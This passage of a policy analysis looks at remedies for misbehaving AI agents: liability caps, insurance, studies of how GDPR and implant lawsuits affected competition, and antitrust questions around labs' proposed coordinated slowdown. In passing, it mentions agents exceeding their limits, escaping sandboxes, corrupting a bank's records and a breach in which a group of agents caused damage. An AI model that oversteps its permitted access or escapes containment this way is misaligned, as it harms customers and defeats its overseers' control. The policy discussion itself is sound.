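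But the large labs have not used this strength to protect customers from rogue agents. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are similar, according to CSIS. A business that pays $60,000 a year and loses $2 million could recover at most $60,000. Both labs promise to reimburse customers for some intellectual property claims, which shows they can offer more when customers insist. CSIS reports that even large businesses accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few frontier labs to choose from. This is fairly direct evidence that market power already affects who pays for harm done by agents.

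An insured start-up could win customers by offering better terms, but the coverage behind those terms would be limited, because a policy's yearly maximum usually applies to all claims combined. If one fault harmed 1,000 customers, a $50 million policy would provide an average of only $50,000 each.

Small deployers may have more trouble getting insured than small developers. AXA XL, a large insurer, added AI cover to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a business that only subscribes to ChatGPT isn't covered. CSIS thinks such customers are harder to insure because they cannot inspect the model they use.

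This makes the position of open-weight models less bad than it first appears. A business that runs one itself might qualify for cover like AXA XL's, and its insurer could test the exact model. By contrast, the insurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers could not evaluate the most advanced closed models because access to them was restricted. However, a business can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and may have no developer to sue. Having no developer to sue matters little if the developer of a closed model would owe only a year's fees. It is unclear how most insurers treat open-weight models.

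Insurance could help a careful newcomer most if insurers charged less for safer agents. Suppose a start-up reduces the yearly chance of an incident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which cuts the expected loss per customer from $20,000 to $4,000. It might have to buy an outside assessment for $210,000, the earlier estimate for a study like METR's. If an insurer believed the results and lowered premiums by as much as the expected loss fell, the savings would cover the assessment once the start-up had 14 customers, even if it was not well known.

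The evidence for this is still thin. AIUC and Lovable show that an insurer can require tests before it sells cover, but not that companies with better results pay less. Car insurance is an encouraging precedent, because insurers fund an institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the history of cyber insurance, concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to check their customers' security. AI insurers could make the same mistake if they were eager to win business.

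If an order or settlement required labs to publish how often their agents exceeded their limits, insurers would have some of the information they now lack and could use it to price policies for other companies. Start-ups would gain more from this than OpenAI, which can already estimate its own risk from its internal records.

Insurance would not protect a start-up from every remedy. California law forbids insurers from covering penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law, as Bonta has done. OpenAI would have to pay any such penalty itself, and so would an insured start-up.

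## What privacy rules and implant lawsuits did to competition

A legal cost that no insurer covers can drive a small company out of business or send its customers to a larger rival. Economists looked for these effects after Europe tightened its privacy law in 2018 and after a wave of American lawsuits over medical implants around 1990. They disagree about some of the results, but their studies are probably the best measurements of how legal burdens change a market.

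### Europe's privacy law and the companies behind websites

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to handle personal data, and may collect only the data they need. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so it burdens a whole industry, whereas an FTC order binds only the company it names.

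Most websites share visitors' data with outside vendors that sell advertising space, count visitors or supply videos. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for what its vendors do with the data, so it has a reason to use fewer vendors and keep the ones it trusts. A business choosing a model for its agents would be in a similar position if the law made deployers liable for what their agents do.

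Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured how websites responded. They combined the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, which gave them more than 27,000 different sites. Their software visited each site as if from France and recorded which vendors' servers the site contacted. They repeated this 14 times, from just before the law took effect to December 2018.

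The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and about 15 per cent fewer a week after it. Three quarters of the drop came within two days. The concentration index (HHI) rose by 17 per cent for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25 per cent for advertising vendors.

The concentration index of 171 is low partly because Johnson and colleagues put every kind of vendor in one market and counted each Google service separately. Google's services together made up 28.8 per cent of all links between sites and vendors before the law and 31.9 per cent a week after it. If the study had counted Google as one company, Google alone would have contributed 829 points (its share squared) to the index before the law and 1,018 after it.

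Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase. Without them, the index fell by 6 per cent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Both companies still lost business (the share of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent), but other vendors lost proportionally more.

The index rose by 25 points both on sites that used a privacy tool, such as a consent form, and on sites that did not. Websites seem to have preferred the large vendors, perhaps because those vendors had better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. Some economists had instead expected consent forms to cause this kind of shift, because visitors might agree more readily to share data with a few familiar companies.

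By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall concentration index had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided within months that they could be less careful about complying. An FTC order with an outside assessor and a penalty for each violation would be harder to ignore. The later figures are also less reliable than the early ones, because websites had been adding vendors for years and there was no control group to show what they would have done without the law.

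The size of the possible fine seems to have influenced sites even though nobody paid one. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest they did so because they earned little from those visitors but still risked 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue. A large AI company might likewise abandon a small but risky line of business if a single failure there could cost it a share of its total revenue.

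### Did the market stay more concentrated?

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller change. It followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. With Google counted as one company, the index rose by only 16 points from about 951, or 1.7 per cent. Google's share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. Part of the difference is probably because the main data came from computers in California, and websites had less reason to change what American visitors received.

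They agree with Johnson and colleagues that the market shrank and that Google lost proportionally less than its competitors. They also found that websites outside the EU cut vendors even when their visitors were also outside the EU and the GDPR did not apply. Some owners may have wanted to avoid the cost of running two versions of a site, or expected similar laws at home. This supports the idea that an order against one AI lab, or a rule in one state, could change what other companies do. Less popular websites changed the most, which suggests that small deployers might react more strongly than large ones.

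Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, cast doubt on the claim that the law mainly hurt small vendors. They studied trackers, the pieces of software that vendors use to follow visitors, on 294 websites until the end of 2019. Unlike the earlier researchers, they had a control group of websites outside the EU. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on the European sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases:

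(22.8 − 16.6) − (19.4 − 9.3) = −3.9 trackers per site.

That is about 15 per cent fewer than Miller and colleagues would have expected without the law. About 2.4 of the missing trackers belonged to companies with a high market share, so small companies did not bear most of the loss.

The calculation assumes that, without the law, European sites would have added as many trackers as the control group did. The control group started with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up, although the researchers' checks on earlier months supported the assumption. In a larger sample of almost 30,000 sites, the law removed only about one tracker per site. There is therefore good evidence of a sudden shift towards Google in 2018, but outside advertising the evidence that it lasted is weak.

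### The missing apps

The GDPR may have done more damage to mobile app makers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and cut the arrival of new ones by 47 per cent.

Their explanation is based on fixed costs. A developer launches an app if it expects the app to earn more than it costs to make, and the GDPR raised that cost while limiting what some apps could earn from advertising. The developer of an existing app already knows what it earns, and will withdraw it if that is less than the cost of complying. Nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so higher costs also prevent some apps that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within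 about a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019, of whom 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens and 48 per cent of additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether, so it may understate the damage.

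Kollnig and Binns (2022), two Oxford computer scientists, think app removals by Google were wrongly attributed to the GDPR. They argue in *Response* that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps left because of the law. On the University of Oxford's website (2022), they explained that Google announced stricter technical requirements in December 2017 and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

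This objection is serious because if the law had made a third of all apps unprofitable, many should also have left Apple's store. Google's better screening of copied and low-quality apps could also explain part of the fall in new arrivals. But the survey is direct evidence that the law stopped some developers, so it probably did have an effect, though one well below a third.

In a literature survey quoted in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, the economist Garrett Johnson wrote that studies had "largely—though not universally" documented harms to firms, along with some objective improvements in privacy. A remedy for rogue agents could likewise be worth having even if it put some start-ups out of business.

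### The lawsuits that reached DuPont

Liability can spread to a company that never dealt with the victim. In the 1980s the American company Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. The patients then sued DuPont, a chemical company that supplied one of the materials.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and that DuPont's total revenue from the joints was a few thousand dollars. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Silicone suppliers faced a similar wave of suits over breast implants.

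DuPont stopped selling materials to manufacturers of permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, and many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance to cover them.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave instead of charging more. Suppose it costs the supplier nothing to make a unit of material, and that at a price of *p* it sells 1 − *p* units. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of *l*, the supplier's profit is

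(p − l)(1 − p),

which is highest at a price of (1 + *l*)/2. With no legal cost, the supplier charges 0.50 and sells 0.50 units. With a legal cost of 0.50, it charges 0.75 and sells half as much. Once the legal cost reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves. A company like DuPont hardly notices, because it sells the same material to many other industries, but its former customers may have nowhere else to go.

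The economists compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients might have avoided those after the scandals. After 1990, companies filed 36 per cent fewer implant patents than the comparison predicted. American inventors cut back more than foreign ones, who could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. This suggests that the shortage of materials, and not just a general fear of implants, was an important cause.

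The decline affected companies of every size, but it was smaller for the six with the most patents. They could afford to protect suppliers against lawsuits and may have found it easier to buy abroad. Innovation in the materials themselves did not fall, even at DuPont. The lawsuits against a large supplier therefore mainly harmed its customers, and they harmed small customers more than the very largest.

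Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protected suppliers of raw materials from liability if they had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and the material was not defective. Four or five years later, implant patents returned to their earlier level relative to other devices. The Act may explain only part of this recovery, because implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered better indemnities.

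More liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which higher liability went together with more research or more patents, possibly because companies had a reason to develop safer products. Their later study of lawsuits against medical device makers, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits but no decline in other categories. The manufacturers also seem to have developed safer devices. The effect on innovation apparently depends heavily on whether victims sue the product's maker or a supplier that many other companies rely on.

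### Is a model developer like DuPont?

If a start-up builds an agent on OpenAI's model, the agent corrupts a bank's records, and the start-up goes bankrupt, the bank would have the same reason to sue OpenAI that Vitek's patients had to sue DuPont. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a natural setting for this problem, because the harm is hard to predict and many of the companies building new products are small.

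OpenAI and Anthropic would find it much harder to leave the market than the chemical companies did, because selling access to models is their main business, whereas implants accounted for a tiny fraction of the chemical companies' sales. The labs would be more likely to refuse particular uses, such as agents that move money, or to serve only customers that could honour an indemnity. Start-ups would probably lose access first. Unlike DuPont, which did not make implants, a frontier lab might also profit from cutting off a customer, because it could sell its own agent instead.

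Developers of open-weight models are closer to DuPont's position. A company that gives a model away may earn nothing from a business that runs it, so even a small risk of being sued could deter it from releasing another. Copies already downloaded would still work, but they would soon fall behind newer models. If releases stopped, the frontier labs would lose some of their cheapest competition, although a foreign developer with no American assets might keep releasing models.

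A law like the 1998 Act could keep models available by protecting developers that sell access to a model but have no part in designing the customer's agent. But it would fit AI less well, because a model's training strongly affects how the finished agent behaves, while a polymer does nothing until somebody makes it into a product. If the agent broke out of its limits because of that training, a court might consider the model defective, and a similar exemption would not apply. If Congress protected developers even then, they would have less reason to train safer models, and the bank in the example might recover nothing.

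### A fixed cost and a cost that rises with use

A remedy's effect on AI labs depends on what kind of cost it creates and which labs have to pay it. In a hypothetical example, Labs A and B each earn $50 billion a year, Lab C earns $500 million, and all three charge $1 per hour of agent work.

One remedy is a programme of audits and security that would cost any lab $50 million a year. Another is monitoring that would cost 2 cents for each hour an agent works, which comes to $1 billion a year each for Labs A and B and $10 million for Lab C. The government could impose either remedy on Lab A alone, on all labs, or only on labs with more than $5 billion in revenue. The table shows the cost as a percentage of each lab's revenue, before any customers switch.

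| Cost and who must pay it | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Who gains on whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, Lab A only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | B and C gain slightly on A |
| Fixed cost, all labs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | A and B gain on C |
| Fixed cost, labs above $5 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | C gains slightly on A and B |
| Cost per hour, Lab A only | 2 | 0 | 0 | B and C gain on A |
| Cost per hour, all labs | 2 | 2 | 2 | Nobody |
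| Cost per hour, labs above $5 billion | 2 | 2 | 0 | C gains on A and B |

A fixed cost for every lab is the worst result for Lab C. An order against Lab C alone would cost it the same 10 per cent, so a settlement with one start-up could hurt that company as much as a badly designed rule for the whole industry. The fixed cost is the heavier of the two for any lab with revenue below

$50 million ÷ 0.02 = $2.5 billion,

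and the hourly cost is heavier for any lab above that.

The hourly cost affects prices more. If all three labs had to pay it, they would probably pass most of it on to customers, as the cigarette makers did after 1998, and their market shares might hardly change. If only Lab A had to pay, it would lose customers if it raised its price, so it would have to accept a lower profit.

Lab A's customers would probably go to Lab B. A and B each have 49.75 per cent of the market and C has 0.5 per cent, which gives an index of about 4,950. If B took ten percentage points from A, the index would rise to about 5,150. An order against one of two equal leaders can therefore make a market more concentrated. Lab C would have to become 21 times as large to take those customers instead, and it would need enough computers to serve them.

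A revenue threshold protects Lab C but may discourage a lab just below it from growing. If both duties start at $5 billion, a lab whose revenue grows from $4.9 billion to $5.1 billion would gain $200 million in revenue but owe $152 million in new costs. If it had to monitor only the hours above the threshold, its new costs would be $52 million. A threshold also exempts small labs whose agents may be just as dangerous as Lab A's. A better rule might exempt small labs from expensive audits but still require them to monitor agents that can enter other companies' systems.

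The table leaves out how customers might react to their own legal risk. The GDPR applied to both Google and smaller vendors, but websites were more likely to keep using Google than smaller vendors. If customers were liable for the agents they deployed, cautious ones might choose Lab A or B even if every lab paid the same 2 per cent.

### How far these comparisons apply to AI

Websites could choose among 165 advertising vendors in Johnson and colleagues' 2018 data, and developers added about 200,000 apps to Google's store every quarter in 2016 and 2017. By contrast, only a few companies train frontier models. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, January 2026) describes computing power as the most significant bottleneck, and the law is a smaller obstacle for a newcomer. If a new lab needed a hypothetical $5 billion for computing, a $50 million compliance programme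 would add 1 per cent to that cost, which would deter few investors who could provide the $5 billion.

Frontier AI also has no company as dominant as Google was in web technology. When website owners worried about the GDPR, Google was the obvious vendor to keep. A worried buyer of AI agents could choose among several large labs, and the two that the FTC has named might seem riskier than the others. Customers could therefore move between the leading labs, which one would not predict from the GDPR studies.

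Time scales are also shorter in AI. Implant makers waited eight years for Congress to act and several more for patents to recover. AI start-ups that lost access to the best models for even one year could fall a generation or more behind. The GDPR's overall effect on vendors faded within about seven months, but in AI, seven months may be long enough for a customer to rebuild its software around another lab's model and stay with it.

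The studies apply better to companies that build agents on somebody else's model. These companies are numerous and often small, and nobody knows in advance which will succeed, so they resemble app developers and implant makers much more than OpenAI does. Küsters and Kullas also report growing use of efficient open-source models, which makes it easier to start such a company. But the fixed cost of an audit could keep some of them from launching an agent, as could a frontier lab that refused to sell them a model for fear of lawsuits.

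## What antitrust law could do that consumer protection law cannot

A frontier lab that refused to sell its model to start-ups could gain market power, whether it refused out of fear of lawsuits or to protect its own agents from competition. The consumer protection law behind the FTC's investigation could do little about this. To make a lab open its business to competitors or sell part of it, the FTC would have to prove an antitrust violation in a separate and usually harder case.

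### Why an order has to match the violation

Antitrust and consumer protection cases can both rest on Section 5, but the FTC's known demands are about safety incidents, marketing and privacy, which suggests a consumer protection case. An order in such a case must address the practice that harmed consumers. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), which concerned a company that sold "Alpacuna" coats containing no vicuña wool. The Court gave the FTC wide discretion over remedies, as long as they were reasonably related to the violation, and told the agency to consider whether an explanation on the label would be enough, without banning the name.

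If OpenAI had exaggerated the safety of its agents, the FTC could make it correct the claim, test the agents and keep records. The correction might help competitors. In the 1970s the FTC made the manufacturer of Listerine spend about $10 million on advertisements admitting that the mouthwash did not prevent colds, and OpenAI could lose customers if it had to make a similar admission. But a court would probably reject an order to share OpenAI's data with a start-up, because sharing data would not correct a false claim.

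Market power is not illegal in itself. To win a monopoly case under the Sherman Act, the government must show that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by shutting out competitors, not just by offering a better product. Courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market. The leader in the first section's imaginary market has 35 per cent, so it would almost certainly win such a case. American law also does not treat two large companies as a joint monopoly merely because they dominate a market together.

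If an FTC safety order delayed OpenAI's models and its customers moved to Google, Google would gain market power legally. The FTC could not use antitrust law to reverse the change, so it would have to consider competition when writing the safety order.

Merger law is easier to use because the government only has to show that a purchase may substantially lessen competition. The FTC could try to stop a frontier lab from buying a rival, or an assessor that other labs depend on, such as Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly tried to buy.

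### What the Google search order contains

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over its dominance of internet search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google, which handled about 90 per cent of American searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google had paid Apple, other device makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine, spending $26.3 billion in 2021 alone. Competitors therefore had trouble reaching users, and without users they could not collect the data they needed to improve.

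Mehta's remedies decision of September 2025 dealt with both problems. Google may no longer make exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant or Gemini AI app. For example, it cannot refuse to license its app store to a phone maker that won't install Gemini. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data. The order lasts six years, and in December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year.

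Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome because Google had not used its ownership of the browser to break the law. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, since a ban could badly hurt the companies that receive the money, such as the browser maker Mozilla. An antitrust remedy, like a consumer protection remedy, has to fit the violation. But blocking competitors can itself be an antitrust violation, so an antitrust remedy can address it.

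The order covers generative AI even though Mehta had not found that Google monopolised it. People had begun to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and he did not want Google to protect its position in generative AI with the kind of contract it had used in search. OpenAI could be one of the main beneficiaries. One of its executives testified that Google had declined its request for access to Google's search technology. Antitrust law could therefore strengthen OpenAI against Google even as a consumer protection order weakened OpenAI.

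Both sides have appealed, so the order could still change. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states want to ban Google from paying for default placement, arguing that it could otherwise use the profits from its illegal conduct to buy new defaults (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google argues that it competed on the merits. Google and the Justice Department asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also disagree about what the existing order requires, and Google complained in October that the government's proposed measures went beyond it (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching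 With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

Some critics think the remedy was too weak. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objected that two judges found that Google broke the law but let it keep its competitive weapons. In the second case, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising technology business. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The FTC also failed to break up Meta, because a judge ruled in 2025 that the company was not a monopoly. The government has failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

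A break-up of OpenAI or Anthropic is very unlikely, since both have stronger competitors than Google had in search. An order to end exclusive contracts is more realistic, but it would probably come late. The Google search case has taken six years and is not over. A lab that lost its customers to an illegal contract in 2026 could be out of business long before a court ended the contract.

### The cloud companies behind the labs

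The FTC has already studied one source of market power in AI. In January 2025, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies invested more than $20 billion in total. In return, they received rights that varied by deal, including shares of revenue, some control over the developers' decisions and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services.

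The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of switching to another cloud company, and give the cloud partners sensitive information that competitors lacked. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The partnerships also gave OpenAI and Anthropic computing power that they could hardly have paid for by themselves. OpenAI has since bought computing power from other cloud companies too, which makes some of the concerns less pressing.

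A safety order could increase this dependence. If the FTC made OpenAI monitor every agent, OpenAI would need more computing power and would pay Microsoft and other cloud companies for it. Unlike a safety order, an antitrust order could change the terms of OpenAI's contracts with these companies, but only if the FTC proved that a contract had harmed competition.

Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented in part from the report, and Holyoak joined him. Ferguson supported publishing the description of the partnerships but not the discussion of how they might harm competition, which he considered speculative. He warned that hasty regulation could stifle AI or drive its development abroad. He also wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI innovators to protect themselves from competition. This suggests he would be more willing to bring an antitrust case against a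 company like Google or Microsoft than against a lab that challenges it.

### Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown

The AI companies have asked for a different change to antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier labs slow down together. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a large group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

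Amodei's plan, which did not call for a stop to training models, began with the outside assessors that Anthropic has since let in. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

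OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed a federal safety framework but said the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. His position and Amodei's are compatible if Altman was talking about safety tests and Amodei about limits on progress, because tests and limits carry very different legal risks.

Some senators had been trying to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Others opposed an exemption, including Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, who said he would never agree to one because the companies could collude and stifle competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

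The administration was hostile too. On 15 September Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both an exemption and new regulations, according to Godoy's (2026) *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. Ferguson was giving his own opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the administration described the request as digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the proposed exemption as broad, while Amodei had called his waiver narrow, so the two sides may have been arguing about different proposals.

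AI companies also reportedly asked for protection from liability, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused. An antitrust exemption would let labs make agreements with one another, whereas a liability shield would let each lab leave victims to bear more of the losses it causes. The shield would also create a problem for competition, because it would help a lab with billions in revenue much more than a start-up with few assets, whose potential losses are already limited by bankruptcy.

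### Why labs might need to slow down together

The best argument for coordination is that a lab cannot slow down alone without losing ground. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If a lab stopped for six months while its rivals kept that pace, their models would end up able to handle tasks

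2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

times as long as before, while its own had not improved. Customers would leave, and the less cautious labs would lead the industry. In 2023 an open letter asked every lab to pause for six months, and none did.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' situation to a puzzle in game theory. The table shows a simple version with two labs, A and B, and invented yearly profits in billions of dollars. A's profit is listed first.

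| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

A earns more by racing whether B slows down (8 instead of 6) or races (4 instead of 1). B has the same incentive, so both race and each earns 4. If they could make a binding agreement to slow down, each would earn 6.

The same table could apply to two cement companies deciding whether to limit production. The labs' extra $4 billion would come partly from spending less on chips and partly from customers, who would wait longer for better models and see fewer price cuts. The public might still be better off with the agreement if racing creates a serious risk to people outside the two companies. But higher profits would tempt the labs to agree even if the safety benefit were small, so their willingness to sign is weak evidence that a slowdown is needed.

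A coordinated slowdown can also lock in the labs' relative positions. If Lab A's models can handle tasks twice as long as Lab B's and both labs pause for six months, A will have the same lead when they resume. Without the pause, B might have used those months to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slower pace. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also proposed a way to structure talks on safety.

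Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside. A leading lab may want to preserve its lead, but it also gives up the most by slowing down while AI is speeding up AI research. The terms of an agreement between labs are a better guide. An agreement that ended on a fixed date and did not cover prices or customers would be less suspicious than one the labs could renew whenever they liked.

### Would an agreement on safety tests need an exemption?

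Under the Sherman Act, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without hearing a justification. A joint promise to stop releasing models closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that Congress had already chosen competition and that courts could not make an exception for an industry that considered competition unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on outsiders, but doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to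 rely on that.

The risk depends heavily on what the labs agree to do. The table applies Felstead's analysis of different kinds of pause to a wider range of agreements.

| What the labs agree to do | Antitrust risk | Need for an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one another about a security flaw | Low | Almost certainly none |
| Run the same safety test and publish the results | Fairly low | Probably none |
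| Let a shared auditor decide when any of them must pause | Moderate to high | Unclear |
| Slow down or stop training together | Very high | Probably needed |

The first kind of agreement has official support. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if it was properly designed. OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents got out of a sandbox without mentioning prices, customers or release dates.

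A common test would also be fairly safe under antitrust law if each lab could decide what to do about a bad result. A 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies register the research with the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. The Act generally does not protect agreements about when companies may sell their products, so the labs could develop a test together but not agree to hold back every model that failed it.

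Even a shared test can harm competition if companies design it to exclude someone. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the association that writes the American electrical code to block approval of plastic conduit, which they said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to what they did. Frontier labs could do something similar by adopting a test that requires developers to monitor everyone who uses their models, which no open-weight model could pass, however safe it was.

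Joint research can also turn into an agreement to delay. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a shared research programme to slow the development and installation of pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. The carmakers had promised to work together on a public danger, much as the AI labs are doing now, and the labs could also agree to delay at their regular meetings under the White House accord.

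The government's encouragement would not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could be guilty of fixing prices even if federal officials had known of their plan and approved it, because Congress had not authorised the plan. The waiver Amodei requested would therefore offer limited protection if it came from the administration alone, because state attorneys general and customers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to.

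On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. Much of their evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. This is weak evidence of an agreement, because companies can express the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. According to Huamani, the subscribers accept that each lab may slow down on its own, and do not object if the labs ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

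Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted government guidance. Several suggested that the Justice Department write letters telling companies whether it would object to a specific plan. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the experts, but the idea is sensible. A lab could describe its proposed safety test before using it, and the government could look for terms that excluded smaller companies. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit, but it would make one less likely to succeed.

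In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to allow cooperation on safety. The Justice Department and the FTC have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. As Altman said, an agreement on safety tests could probably go ahead without an antitrust exemption. But Amodei was right that limits on the pace of progress would need help from the government.

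Congress could provide that help without an exemption. Felstead notes that if a law required every lab to stop at a certain point, a lab that obeyed would not be conspiring with its competitors. Amodei moved toward this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded assessors and would limit the speed of AI development. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would remain, because a start-up might have to pay for the same audits as Anthropic.

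### What Ferguson's suspicion implies for remedies

If Ferguson applies the same reasoning to his own agency's orders, he should avoid remedies that the leading labs design together. He would have reason to reject a joint settlement that let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write a common testing standard, particularly if smaller companies then had to meet it. Separate orders based on each lab's failures would fit his views better. For example, the FTC could require OpenAI to keep its monitors running and Anthropic to check its vendors' test environments.

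He should also prefer orders that specify a result over those that specify whom a company must hire. If an order requires companies to prove that an agent cannot leave its sandbox, a start-up can find a cheap way to prove it. Requiring them to hire one of a few approved assessors would create the kind of barrier he has criticised.

An order against one lab would still favour its rivals unless the FTC settled with several labs at about the same time. The agency could also publish its findings so that companies outside the investigation could fix the same weaknesses without making agreements with each other.

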